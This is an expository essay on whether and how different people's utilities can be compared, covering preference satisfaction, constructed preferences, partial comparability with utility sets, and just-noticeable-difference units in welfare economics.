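Suppose we know only how each person ranks the options. Ann ranks a banana first, an apple second and a coconut third, so the apple has one option above it and one below. If we now distinguish ripe bananas from green ones, the apple has two options above it, though nothing about Ann has changed. If we include lotteries, it has infinitely many options above it and infinitely many below. Even a well-defined count would depend on which options Ann has thought of, which has no moral importance. Rankings therefore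 give us only three positions to compare between people: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between.

(This also deals with the utility monster, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary being who gets more utility from everything than anyone else does. If utility only records order, the monster's claim makes no sense.)

One could try to compare Ann and Bob by asking, as Harsanyi's observer does, whether it is preferable to be Ann with an apple or Bob with a strawberry. Hausman asked whose preference this would be. A bystander's preference doesn't show who is better off, because Bob's welfare doesn't depend on what bystanders want, and someone might prefer to be Bob because Bob is noble rather than because he is better off. Someone who prefers Ann's position because Ann is better off has already made the comparison, so the preference can't be its basis. Hausman thought Harsanyi's function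 V doesn't help either. We know roughly how upbringing and temperament give people their preferences, but to compare Ann with Bob we would need laws connecting each pattern of preferences to some impersonal measure of satisfaction, and we have no evidence for any such laws.

Preferences over lotteries show how far apart options are, as well as their order. If a person's utilities have no upper or lower limit, every option is infinitely far from both ends, and comparison still fails. But if the ranking has a top and a bottom, each option lies some fraction of the way up. For example, if a banana is the best thing Ann or Bob can conceive of and a coconut is the worst, then an apple satisfies Ann's preferences to degree 0.5 and a strawberry satisfies Bob's to degree 0.75, so Bob with a strawberry is better satisfied than Ann with an apple.

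Hausman thought that the zero-one rule followed from the meaning of preference satisfaction, whereas other writers had defended it as a fair way to treat people. If Ann and Bob are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither's preferences can be less satisfied than the other's. Anyone who places Ann lower than Bob must be thinking of something other than preference satisfaction, such as how she feels.

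He added an argument about changing preferences. Suppose Bob is at the bottom of his ranking, and his preferences then change until they are exactly like Ann's, with Bob still at the bottom. He must now be as badly off as Ann would be at the bottom of hers. But he was at the bottom throughout, so the change made him no worse off, and the two bottoms must have been equally bad from the start.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks that Ann's bottom is worse than Bob's will say that the change did make him worse off. The first argument is more persuasive, but only if a preference is just a position in a ranking. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, uses "utility" to mean the intensity of a preference. On that definition, two people can both be at 0.5 even though one wants the best option ten times as intensely as the other, so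 the zero-one rule may give the wrong answer. Weintraub also concludes that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail.

Hausman argues that the zero-one rule is correct, but he also calls it unfair. Two people might have the same ordinary life. One can imagine extraordinary bliss, which stretches the top of her scale and puts her actual life lower on it. The other can vividly imagine misery, which stretches the bottom of his scale and puts his life higher. The rule counts him as better off, though few people would agree. Hausman takes such cases as reasons to reject the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, rather than to adjust the rule. If the theory commits us to the rule, and the rule gives the wrong answers about welfare, then the theory is false.

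He considered two ways of saving the theory. The first counts only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This removes some extravagant wishes, but he thought the rule would still be ethically implausible. The second treats preference satisfaction only as evidence of welfare. But preference satisfaction is hard to measure, which makes it poor evidence, and economists who use it this way still have to explain what welfare is.

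The premise that a theory of welfare must permit acceptable comparisons may rule out too many theories. Weintraub argues that, if true, it can also be used against other plausible accounts of what is good for people. Accounts based on pleasure are an obvious candidate, because Robbins's argument was already about satisfaction, and replacing preferences with feelings doesn't let us observe Bob's mind.

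Hausman assumed that people's preferences are consistent and don't change. He thought that dropping these assumptions would only make comparison harder. A preference cycle makes it harder because it has no top or bottom. And if Ann's preferences change, someone has to decide which of her rankings the outcome should satisfy. Hausman also doubted that many people have preferences orderly enough for the zero-one rule to apply. If he is right, the theory has no way to make most of the comparisons it needs.

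### Preferences that people make up when asked

Some psychologists and economists doubt that people have settled rankings. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they rejected. From this and later work, they and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering a question instead of recalling one they already had.

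In 1990, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate the idea that people form preferences only when asked for them. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says they are nothing until he calls them. If preferences work this way, it makes no sense to ask how well an outcome satisfied Ann's preference before she had one. And if she ranks options one way when asked for a price and another way when offered a choice, there may be no fact about which ranking is really hers. This problem arises even without comparing Ann to Bob.

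The economist Robert Sugden has argued on similar grounds against picturing each person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that makes mistakes. He thinks economists should assess what opportunities people have rather than how well an outcome satisfies their preferences.

How much comparison this rules out depends on how much people's answers vary. Suppose Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a strawberry, and their scales match. Depending on how we ask, the apple falls anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 on Ann's scale, and the strawberry anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 on Bob's. The ranges overlap, so we can't say which of them is better satisfied. But if Ann gets a bruised apple instead, and it falls below 0.2 however we ask, then Bob is better satisfied on every version of their preferences.

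Some preferences hardly vary. People prefer a mild headache to severe burns whether a researcher asks them to choose, to rate the two or to name a price for avoiding each. Their answers vary much more when the question is unfamiliar, such as how much they would pay to protect a distant wetland. Even if people construct the preference about burns afresh each time, we have a ranking to work with if they always construct the same one.

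So the argument from constructed preferences rules out fine comparisons but still allows many coarse ones, provided that we can match Ann's scale to Bob's. Robbins argued that we can't, and if he is right, coarse comparisons are ruled out too. If Bob's mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as Ann's, his mild headache might be worse than her burns.

### Everyday comparisons

Hardly anyone believes that the pain of headaches and burns cannot be compared between people, and people make much subtler comparisons without hesitation. Rossi discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which two children have to share a can of soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to clam chowder. Both children recognise that Adam's preference is stronger than Eve's, and they agree to have the chowder.

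Rossi replies that their agreement shows only that they believe their preferences can be compared. They may have settled on whatever seemed fair, or decided that disgust is a better reason than mild fondness. They may also have followed a bargaining rule that doesn't compare utilities at all. Hausman similarly answered that people do compare how well off they are, but that we have little reason to think they are comparing degrees of preference satisfaction.

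These explanations are possible, but a sceptic who holds that no comparison is ever true must still accept that the children are no more right about Adam and Eve than the high-caste man is about his neighbours. Many people will find that harder to believe than any premise in Robbins's argument.

Harsanyi thought that ordinary scientific method was enough to answer the sceptic. If two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, it would be "a completely gratuitous hypothesis" to suppose that one of them secretly feels things more strongly. The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that the evidence gives us no reason to postulate anything about how the strength of their feelings compares. Harsanyi had suggested that one man works for lower wages than another because his robust physique makes the work less unpleasant. Davidson pointed out that we can multiply one worker's utilities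 by any positive number and still predict the same choices.

Rossi makes this precise by comparing three theories of two people who behave identically. According to the first, their preferences are equally strong; according to the second, they aren't; and the third makes no claim about their relative strength. All three explain the behaviour equally well, and the third assumes the least. Simplicity therefore counts against a hidden difference between the two people, but it doesn't establish that their preferences are equally strong.

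### Davidson on interpretation

Davidson nevertheless thought that comparisons have a basis, and that we rely on it whenever we understand another person. Suppose Bob makes a noise and reaches for a strawberry. To work out what he wants, Ann has to assign him beliefs and desires, and she can only assign ones she can describe in her own terms. She must assume that he is largely consistent, and that similar things cause similar beliefs and desires in both of them. If she found almost no overlap between his mind and hers, she would have more reason to think she had misread him than to think he was so different from her. On this view, Ann already uses her own values as a standard when she works out what Bob desires, rather than discovering his desires first and then looking for a scale on which to compare them with hers.

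This explains why scepticism feels so artificial, but it may not provide a unit for comparing different people's utilities. Rossi grants that Ann must treat Bob's preferences as having contents, a structure and different strengths relative to one another. But Ann can understand everything Bob does without assuming that his strongest desire is as strong as hers. Davidson admitted that rescaled utilities would explain Bob's behaviour just as well.

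Rossi's later article *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also finds that Davidson's argument fails as he stated it. One reason is the philosopher Barry Stroud's 1968 objection that arguments of this kind may show that we have to believe something without showing that it is true. The article still holds that a reformulated version has some force against the sceptic.

### List on evidence and convention

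List agrees with the sceptics about the evidence but denies that it makes comparison impossible. Evidence underdetermines a theory if it fits both the theory and a rival that contradicts it. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that all possible observations underdetermine even physics, though he accepted that there is a fact about which physical theory is true. A question is indeterminate only if the evidence leaves it open and there is also no fact about the answer.

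Quine thought that translation was indeterminate in this stronger sense. If a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears, the word might mean "rabbit", but with suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary it might also mean "undetached rabbit part". Translators still manage by using simplicity and established convention to choose among the dictionaries that fit the evidence, and List thinks we can compare utilities in the same way.

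He starts by imagining that we know everyone's preferences over all lotteries and have a perfect record of their facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity. We could still multiply one person's utilities by 10 if we also assumed that each unit of her utility produces a tenth as much physical response. The new theory would fit every observation as well as the old one. Robbins's remark about blood tests therefore applies to brain scans too.

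List proposes two ways to choose between such theories. We can adopt the principle that equal signals indicate equal utilities unless we have evidence to the contrary. Or we can pick two conditions, such as severe deprivation and having plenty of everything, and stipulate that moving from the first to the second is an equal gain for everybody. The second method needs only preferences over lotteries, and it makes gains and losses comparable between people.

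List accepts that a sceptic can reject both principles without contradicting any observation. He denies only that our choice between them has to be arbitrary. His view is closer to Robbins's than it first appears, since Robbins also thought that people compare satisfactions by convention. They differ mainly over how much a convention can justify. A convention may be enough for cooking lunch or setting taxes, but someone who adds up utilities to discover which world is best needs a reason to think that a different convention, which ranks a different world first, would be wrong.

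List's argument also answers Robbins better than it answers Hausman, because List restricts it to utility as something a person experiences. A racing heart may be evidence of how Bob feels, but if Bob wants people to read his novel after his death, no measurement of his body will show whether that preference is satisfied.

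## The case for partial comparison when preferences have gaps

List's conventions fix one exact scale for everybody, although neither people's preferences nor any measurement supports that much precision. Several economists have tried to work out how much of a social ranking is possible without such a scale, accepting that preferences have gaps and that comparisons between people are rough. Some pairs of outcomes usually stay unranked, but the planner can rank many pairs that the Pareto principle leaves unranked.

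### Several utility functions for one person

Suppose Ann likes X best and Z least, so we set X at 1 and Z at 0. She prefers Y to any lottery with less than a 40% chance of X (and Z otherwise), and she prefers any lottery with more than an 80% chance of X to Y. In between she has no preference. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that someone like Ann, who satisfies the other axioms but not completeness, still has a utility function that agrees with every preference she has. Setting Y at 0.6 gives one such function. But it also ranks Y above a 50% chance of X, and Ann has no preference between those two, so we can't recover the gap in her preferences from the function.

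*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) solved this problem with a set of utility functions. Ann's set has one function for each value of Y from 0.4 to 0.8, and she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in her set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. Some of the functions give Y a higher expected utility than a 50% chance of X and others give it a lower one, so she has no preference between the two. Any preferences that satisfy the axioms apart from completeness (with a slightly stronger form of continuity) have such a set.

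The set is also essentially unique, though we can rescale its functions and drop any that lie between others. For Ann, the functions with Y at 0.4 and at 0.8 are enough, because a lottery that scores higher than Y on both also scores higher on every function between them.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) gives two reasons for using such sets, and the mathematics is the same for both. Ann may be unable to rank some options, or she may have exact preferences that the planner has only partly discovered.

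### What Pareto requires of the planner

Danan and colleagues let the planner have a utility set too. They assume Harsanyi's Pareto principle without its clause about strict preference, and they prove that every function in the planner's set has the form

u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + constant

where each uᵢ comes from person i's set and no weight is negative. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case in which every set contains a single function. (The proof needs a technical condition, without which some of the planner's functions may only be limits of such sums. The condition holds whenever a finite number of functions is enough to describe each person, as it is for Ann.)

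Bob has no gaps in his preferences. He values X at 0, Y at 0.5 and Z at 1. For now, we assume that his scale matches Ann's and that both have a weight of 1.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 1 |

X and Z tie at 1. A planner who uses all of Ann's functions can't rank Y against either of them, since Y's total may be higher or lower.

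But Pareto doesn't require the planner to use all of Ann's functions. One planner could keep only the function with Y at 0.8 and rank Y best, with a total of 1.3, while another could keep only the function with Y at 0.4 and rank Y worst, with 0.9. Both satisfy the theorem, which requires each of the planner's functions to come from some combination of individual functions but doesn't require the planner to use every combination. A planner who drops functions ranks more pairs than before, and so still respects every preference that everybody shares. Even if everyone had Ann's gap, the planner could keep the 0.8 function and rank Y above a 70% chance of X, although nobody has a preference between them.

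Pareto also lets the weights depend on which functions the planner picks. Ann could count three times as much as Bob if Y is worth 0.4 to her, and a third as much if it is worth 0.8.

Harsanyi's original condition, which applies only when everyone is indifferent, lets the planner use two of Ann's functions at once and give one a negative weight. Subtracting her 0.4 function from her 0.8 function leaves 0 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0 for Z. The planner would rank Y above X on Ann's behalf, although all of her functions put X first.

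### Respecting a shared refusal to judge

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a principle they call Pareto*, under which the planner must not judge one lottery to be at least as good as another if no individual does. Suppose some people think policy A is better than policy B and the rest can't decide. Ordinary Pareto doesn't apply, because not everybody prefers A. But nobody thinks B is at least as good as A, and Kurata and Nakamura count this as an agreement that the planner should respect.

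Adding a disaster D, worth −1 to both Ann and Bob, shows how the principle restricts the planner. The planner compares a coin toss between X and Z with a lottery that gives Y 99% of the time and D otherwise. For Bob the coin toss is worth 0.5 and the lottery 0.485, so he prefers the coin toss. For Ann the coin toss is worth 0.5 and the lottery anywhere from 0.386 to 0.782, so she has no preference. Neither judges the lottery to be at least as good as the coin toss, so Pareto* forbids the planner from ranking it higher. A planner who keeps only Ann's 0.8 function violates this, because the lottery then totals 1.267 and the coin toss 1. A planner who uses Ann's whole set gives the lottery a total anywhere from 0.871 to 1.267, which can be below or above 1, and so leaves the pair unranked.

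Kurata and Nakamura prove that Pareto* holds exactly when, however we pick one function from each person's set, the planner's set contains a weighted sum of the functions we picked. This is the mirror image of Danan and colleagues' result. The theorem requires at least one pair of outcomes that every function of every person ranks the same way, such as Y and D here. Without such a pair, people's preferences might be exactly opposed, so that their functions cancel out.

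Therefore, if everyone's set contains a certain function, the planner's set contains it too. If the planner also satisfies ordinary Pareto and everyone has the same set, the planner must have that set too, up to rescaling. The planner can then no longer rank two options that everyone leaves unranked.

The weights are still almost as free as before. They can differ from one combination to the next, and some can be 0. A planner who used only Bob's function would satisfy both principles, because Bob's function equals a weighted sum of his and any of Ann's, with a weight of 0 on hers. Harsanyi's argument uses a stricter form of Pareto that excludes this case. Bob finds X exactly as good as an even chance of Z or D, and Ann much prefers X, so the stricter form requires the planner to prefer X too.

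How convincing Pareto* is depends on why Ann has a gap. If she has thought about Y and can't rank it, a planner who picks 0.8 attributes a preference to her that she doesn't have. If she has an exact preference that the planner hasn't discovered, picking 0.8 is a guess, which may be reasonable when someone has to decide.

### Letting Bob's weight vary

The planner also needs to know how Bob's scale compares with Ann's. Let Ann's weight be 1 and Bob's be w. The weighted total is then 1 for X, w for Z, and between 0.4 + 0.5w and 0.8 + 0.5w for Y.

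| Bob's weight | What the planner can rank |
|---|---|
| below 0.4 | X above Y, Y above Z |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | X and Y both above Z |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | X against Z only (they tie at 1) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | Y and Z both above X |
| above 1.6 | Z above Y, Y above X |

A planner who knows only that w is between 0.5 and 0.75 can therefore reject Z, but can't choose between X and Y.

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, proposed treating comparability as a matter of degree. He observed that economists had concentrated on full comparability and none, although people often make judgements that need something in between. In his model, the planner considers a range of possible weights on people's utilities and ranks one outcome above another only if its weighted total is higher for every set of weights in the range. If the range includes all positive weights, the planner can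 rank only the pairs that the Pareto criterion ranks, and if it contains only one set of weights, the planner has a complete utilitarian ranking.

When w could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the planner can't rank any two of X, Y and Z. But suppose another outcome, V, is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.5 to Bob. If the planner moves from X to V, Ann loses 0.1 and Bob gains 0.5, which raises the weighted total whenever w is above 0.2. The planner can therefore rank V above X, even though the Pareto criterion doesn't apply because Ann prefers X.

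Sen's own example was whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose Nero gained 1 on his scale and each of a million other Romans lost 1 on theirs. The fire lowered the total as long as the other Romans' average weight was more than a millionth of Nero's. Jevons thought one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another. Even if Nero's mind was that much more susceptible than everyone else's, the other Romans' losses would still add up to a thousand times his gain.

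A planner can reach a firm verdict on Nero by assuming only a very loose limit on how much minds can differ, which weakens the sceptic's position. But a sceptic who follows Robbins will reject any limit.

### Where a limit could come from

In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) argues that we already make rough comparisons and have good reason to trust some of them. He first compares Zara, who is healthy, comfortable and safe along with her family and friends, to Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his. Zara is better off on any theory of well-being. If their circumstances were about equal, it might be impossible to tell which of them was happier.

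He also argues from the comparisons people make within a single life. A woman who judges that she enjoys playing the piano more now than as a teenager is comparing two minds with different tastes. So is someone who considers therapy, an education or an addictive drug, because each would make her a somewhat different person. If people can compare their own past and future selves in this way, they can plausibly make at least some comparisons between themselves and others. But this assumes that people remember their earlier feelings accurately, which Kahneman and colleagues give reason to doubt. The woman's memory also gives her a connection to her teenage self that she doesn't have to Bob.

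Pivato's model ranks combinations of a mind and its circumstances, and it allows gaps in the ranking. The first axiom is that the ranking must agree with each mind's own ranking of circumstances. The second is that for any position Ann could be in, there must be some position in which Bob would be at least as well off and another in which he would be no better off. This axiom is very weak, but it is the one a sceptic about comparison would not accept.

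The model makes comparisons less precise as minds become less alike. In one version, everyone shares a zero, but their units may differ in size by up to a constant factor for each step of psychological distance. If the factor is 2 and Bob is one step away from Ann, his weight is between 1/2 and 2. At three steps, it is between 1/8 and 8. Pivato writes about human minds. For a sum over all conscious beings, the distances could be much greater, which would widen the ranges.

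In another version, people's utility scales share a unit but may have different zeros. This makes comparisons of people's utility levels less precise, but it doesn't affect comparisons of total utility between outcomes with the same population.

The gaps in the ranking may exist because we don't know the facts or because there is no fact to know, as Quine held for translation. Pivato uses physics to illustrate the difference. An observer may be unable to tell which of two distant events happened first, though in classical physics one of them did, unless they were simultaneous. In special relativity, some pairs of events have no order.

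One way to construct the ranking is to have each member of a jury compare everyone's well-being in full, then accept only the comparisons on which all the jurors agree. Another is to imagine several candidate "hedometers", instruments that would measure well-being in standard units. Nobody has such an instrument or could verify one, but we could still accept the comparisons on which all the plausible candidates agree. As with the utility set, both methods use agreement among several imperfect scales in place of one exact scale. Neither method solves List's problem, because someone must still choose the jurors or decide which hedometers are plausible.

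Even rules for comparison that look harmless can turn out to be inconsistent. Pivato discusses a result by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu about measuring quality of life on several scales, such as health and wealth. Suppose that anyone who scores higher on both is better off, whoever they are. Ann prefers scores of 2 for health and 1 for wealth to scores of 1 and 2, and Bob prefers the reverse. Then:

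- Bob at (1, 2) is worse off than Ann at (1.01, 2.01), who scores higher on both.
- Ann at (1.01, 2.01) is worse off than Ann at (2, 1), because she cares more about health.
- Ann at (2, 1) is worse off than Bob at (2.01, 1.01), who scores higher on both.
- Bob at (2.01, 1.01) is worse off than Bob at (1, 2), because he cares more about wealth.

This puts Bob at (1, 2) below himself. We could avoid the cycle by comparing Ann with Bob only when one of them scores higher by a margin large enough to outweigh the difference in their tastes.

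If a planner's comparisons are consistent, even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the Pareto-optimal outcomes to a fairly small subset, as Pivato (2009) shows in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. For choices under risk, he evaluates a world by the kind of lottery that Harsanyi's observer faces. The comparisons between such lotteries have gaps, so the ranking of worlds does too. He proves that any social ranking that meets his conditions must agree with this ranking on every pair of worlds it covers. He also argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to transfer wealth from the extremely rich to the extremely poor.

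Gaps can also come from moral disagreement. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) have in mind decisions about pandemics and the global environment, where people disagree about how strongly to oppose inequality. They follow Sen in arguing that a partial ranking can still give practical answers.

### More people, more gaps

Adding people doesn't make the gaps average out. If 1,000 people share Ann's gap and have equal weights, Y's total utility can be anywhere from 400 to 800. An outcome worth 0.9 to each of them totals 900 and beats Y. But an outcome worth 0.6 to each totals 600, which the planner can't rank against Y.

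The result is very different if the gaps exist only because the planner doesn't know people's exact values. Suppose each of the 1,000 people has an exact value for Y, and these values are independent and evenly spread between 0.4 and 0.8. Most of the variation then cancels out, and the total is almost certain to lie between 585 and 615. The planner can confidently rank Y above an outcome worth 0.55 to each person and below one worth 0.65. This reasoning doesn't apply if people have no exact values, because the probabilities are about those values.

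Small gaps can also block a clear improvement. Suppose a million people can't decide whether a new coin design is very slightly better or worse than the old one, and the change is worth between −0.00001 and 0.00001 to each of them. Together they contribute between −10 and 10. If the new coin also spares one person an allergic reaction worth 1, the total is between −9 and 11, so a planner who gives everyone equal weight can't call the change an improvement, even though one person clearly gains and nobody clearly loses. Ignoring the small gaps would solve the problem, but it would discard combinations of functions, which Pareto* was meant to prevent.

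Comparisons between people can become less precise in larger groups too. *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008) assumes that if two separate groups both prefer one option to another, so does the combined group. Comparisons of units must then be consistent with each other. If one unit for Ann counts as much as two for Bob, and one for Bob as much as three for Cat, then one for Ann must count as much as six for Cat. The 2000 version of the paper notes that n − 1 linked comparisons determine all the weights in a group of n people with complete preferences. A group of 1,000 therefore needs 999 comparisons, not one for each of its 499,500 pairs.

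So few comparisons are enough only if each one is exact. If each is accurate only to within a factor of 2, the relative weight of two people ten links apart is known only to within a factor of 1,024. Comparing everyone directly with Ann would work better, because any two people would then be at most two links apart and their relative weight would be known to within a factor of 4.

### Gaps that come from uncertain odds

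Kurata and Nakamura's 2026 theorem assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. They had reached a much more negative result a month earlier, when they studied people who have exact tastes but are unsure of the odds. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, illustrate it with two politicians, also named Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. What the reform is worth depends on international events:

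| | Events go one way | Events go the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 |
| Total | −40 | −40 |

Ann and Bob both think the first column has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 the reform is worth 10 to Ann, so she doesn't judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. At 0.2 the reform is worth 10 to Bob, so he doesn't either. Under Pareto*, the planner therefore can't judge the status quo to be at least as good. But the reform has a total of −40 whatever happens, so a planner who adds their utilities with equal weights has to prefer the status quo.

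The conflict is general. Suppose that for each person there is a pair of outcomes that only that person cares about. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a planner who satisfies Pareto* can then give positive weight to several people only if they all hold the same single probability distribution. Otherwise, one person's tastes determine the planner's preferences, even if everyone has the same range of probabilities in mind.

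They call the agreement between the politicians spurious because Ann and Bob reach it using different probabilities. The same principle works for tastes because Ann can value Y at 0.8 and Bob at 0.5 and both be right about themselves, whereas the probability of an international event can't be both 0.8 and 0.2.

Kurata and Nakamura respond by applying Pareto* only where people's tastes don't conflict. The planner can then add utilities again and must represent every combination of people's probabilities. But shared refusals no longer restrict the planner when one person's gain is another's loss, which is when we need comparisons between people.

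### Why utility sets don't cover cycles

Utility sets require independence, so they can't represent Allais's choices. They also can't represent preference cycles. If every function in a set assigns A at least as much utility as B, and B at least as much as C, then every function assigns A at least as much as C. Preferences defined by agreement among all the functions are therefore transitive.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, discuss two ways of using several probability distributions to judge whether one option is at least as good as another. If all the distributions have to support the judgement, preferences are transitive but may have gaps. Relaxing this requirement so that one distribution is enough makes preferences complete, but they may no longer be transitive.

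The same contrast applies to sets of utility functions, but even the second rule can't reproduce the car buyer's cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under that rule, she strictly prefers A to B only if the functions again agree, with every one ranking A above B, so her strict preferences are transitive and only her ties can fail to be.

Majority rule can reproduce her cycle. Suppose one function ranks the cars A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Pivato insists on a unanimous jury because even a two-thirds majority could produce cycles like this in the comparisons of well-being.

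A planner could treat the three cars as unranked for this buyer. That turns the cycle into a gap, but it overrules all three of her preferences among the cars. The planner can still count her preference for any of the three cars over walking to work.

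## The case for comparing experiences instead of preferences

A planner could also ignore the car buyer's preferences and ask how much she would enjoy each car. If a month with A brings her 5 units of pleasure, B 4 and C 7, C is best for her, even though she would swap C for B. On this view, which goes back to Bentham, each uᵢ in the formula for W measures how a being feels. The being's capacity to feel is also the reason we included it in the formula.

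The view is attractive in cases where people choose the more painful of two experiences. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues published in 1993, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. A planner who compares experiences would spare these people the extra pain that a planner who follows preferences would give them.

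Ignoring preferences gets rid of their cycles and gaps, but the planner still needs a unit to add Ann's pleasure to Bob's.

### The smallest noticeable difference as a unit

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Edgeworth proposed a way to compare pleasure between people. He measured pleasure by intensity and time, and took the smallest increase a person can perceive as the unit of each. He counted one unit of intensity for one unit of time as the same amount of pleasure, whoever felt it. He also imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would plot a person's pleasure from moment to moment, so that the area under the curve would measure their happiness. He admitted that the equality of the units was "a first principle incapable of proof", and compared it to the rule in probability theory that cases we can't tell apart are equally likely.

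Psychologists call such a unit a just noticeable difference and usually define it as the smallest change that a person detects 75% of the time. Someone with a sweet tooth may not taste the difference between coffee with 2 spoons of sugar and coffee with 1.9, or between 1.9 and 1.8, but still prefer 2 to 1.8. Her indifference isn't transitive, so she violates one of the four axioms, as does anyone with ordinary senses.

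Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, use this defect to find a common unit. They assume that a person strictly prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) is greater than some threshold δ. Choices between sure outcomes then reveal roughly how many steps of size δ lie between any two options, whereas without a threshold they would reveal only the order. Dividing u by δ expresses utility in the person's own noticeable steps.

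Their main axiom, Consistency, covers changes to one person's goods that leave everyone else's goods exactly as they were. The planner must prefer such a change if that person does, and must treat it as too small to matter if that person can't notice it. The planner has a threshold too, δ₀. A gain of exactly one step for Ann must therefore move the planner exactly one of the planner's own steps, however much Bob has, and the same holds for Bob. Three steps for Ann and two for Bob then move the planner five steps. The planner's utility, give or take a constant, is

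(δ₀/δ_A)·u_A + (δ₀/δ_B)·u_B

at least for outcomes that are whole numbers of steps apart. Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open, but here a single axiom gives both the addition and the weights.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same sum in 1975 from a different axiom, which says that society should prefer an option if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. He calls his result unweighted utilitarianism, while Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs weighted, but Ng points out that the two differ only in their units. He measures everyone's utility in noticeable steps from the start, so every weight is 1.

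Ng also notes that Consistency is plausible only if people care only about their own goods. If Ann's new car makes Bob envious, the planner shouldn't simply adopt Ann's preference. One can repair the axiom by holding everyone else's utility fixed instead of their goods, but then data on what people buy are no longer enough.

Argenziano and Gilboa's version doesn't help with the car buyer, because it still starts from preferences, and even a utility function with a threshold can't represent her cyclic preferences. The planner can disregard the cycle only by counting steps in felt happiness, as Ng prefers to do where happiness and preference differ.

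### Twice the discrimination, twice the weight

Suppose we have 30 grams of honey to divide between Ann and Bob. Ann notices when her portion grows by 10%, and Bob only when his grows by 21%. Going from 10 grams to 12.1 is one noticeable step for Bob but two for Ann, who also notices the change at 11. On a scale that gives both the same utility for the same portion, Ann's threshold is half of Bob's, so her utility gets twice the weight of his. The total number of steps is highest when she gets 20 grams and he gets 10. Compared with an equal split, she gains about three steps and he loses about two.

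The rule favours whoever notices more differences, and whether this is acceptable seems to depend on the example. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 metres between the car park and the door, while a healthy driver may not, so the rule gives the disabled driver the nearest space. An extra $100 makes many noticeable differences to a poor person's daily life and few to a rich person's, so the rule supports progressive taxation. Argenziano and Gilboa think the rule matches common moral intuitions in such cases.

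But they also describe a case where the rule looks outrageous. Two people will each get a bottle of wine. One bottle is exquisite and the other is ordinary, and only one of the people is a connoisseur. The connoisseur perceives many steps between the bottles and the layperson hardly any, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle, even if she acquired her palate by being rich.

They reply that people can learn. In a two-period model, drinking good wine in the first period makes a person more sensitive to it in the second. The sum may then be higher if the layperson drinks some now, because society will later have two "jnd-producing engines" instead of one. But this only helps people who can learn. If illness has permanently dulled Bob's sense of taste, educating him adds nothing to the sum, and the rule still favours Ann.

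Giving Bob less seems fair if he really enjoys honey less, but the thresholds may not show that. Ng (1996), in *Happiness Surveys*, says he can distinguish many shades of a colour on his fence without caring which it is, so he counts a noticeable difference only if it changes how well off someone feels. That excludes differences Ann doesn't care about, but it doesn't show that her steps are as intense as Bob's. Bob might have half as many steps, each twice as intense. He would then enjoy the honey as much as she does, and Edgeworth's principle rules this out only by assumption.

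The 75% criterion is also arbitrary. Suppose Ann's attention sometimes wanders, so that her threshold is half of Bob's at 75% but equal to his at 90%. Her weight then drops from twice Bob's to the same as Bob's if psychologists use 90% instead. Consistency can hold at both criteria only if everyone's thresholds grow in the same proportion when the criterion rises.

### Measuring how people feel

Ng tried the unit on 41 graduate students in Beijing in 1993. After an hour or so of explanation, he asked them to think of something they moderately liked to eat or drink and to estimate how many units of pleasure a serving gave them. In his example, a cup of coffee lasts 50 seconds, the shortest enjoyment the drinker can perceive lasts half a second, and the average intensity is two just perceivable steps, so the coffee is worth (50 ÷ 0.5) × 2 = 200 units. The students then expressed a week's happiness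 and unhappiness in servings, which averaged 653 for happiness and 398 for unhappiness.

The average serving was worth 413 units, with a standard deviation of 514. This spread may reflect both real differences in pleasure and different ways of counting, and the survey can't separate the two. The students also estimated their thresholds by reflection, without being tested with real cups of coffee.

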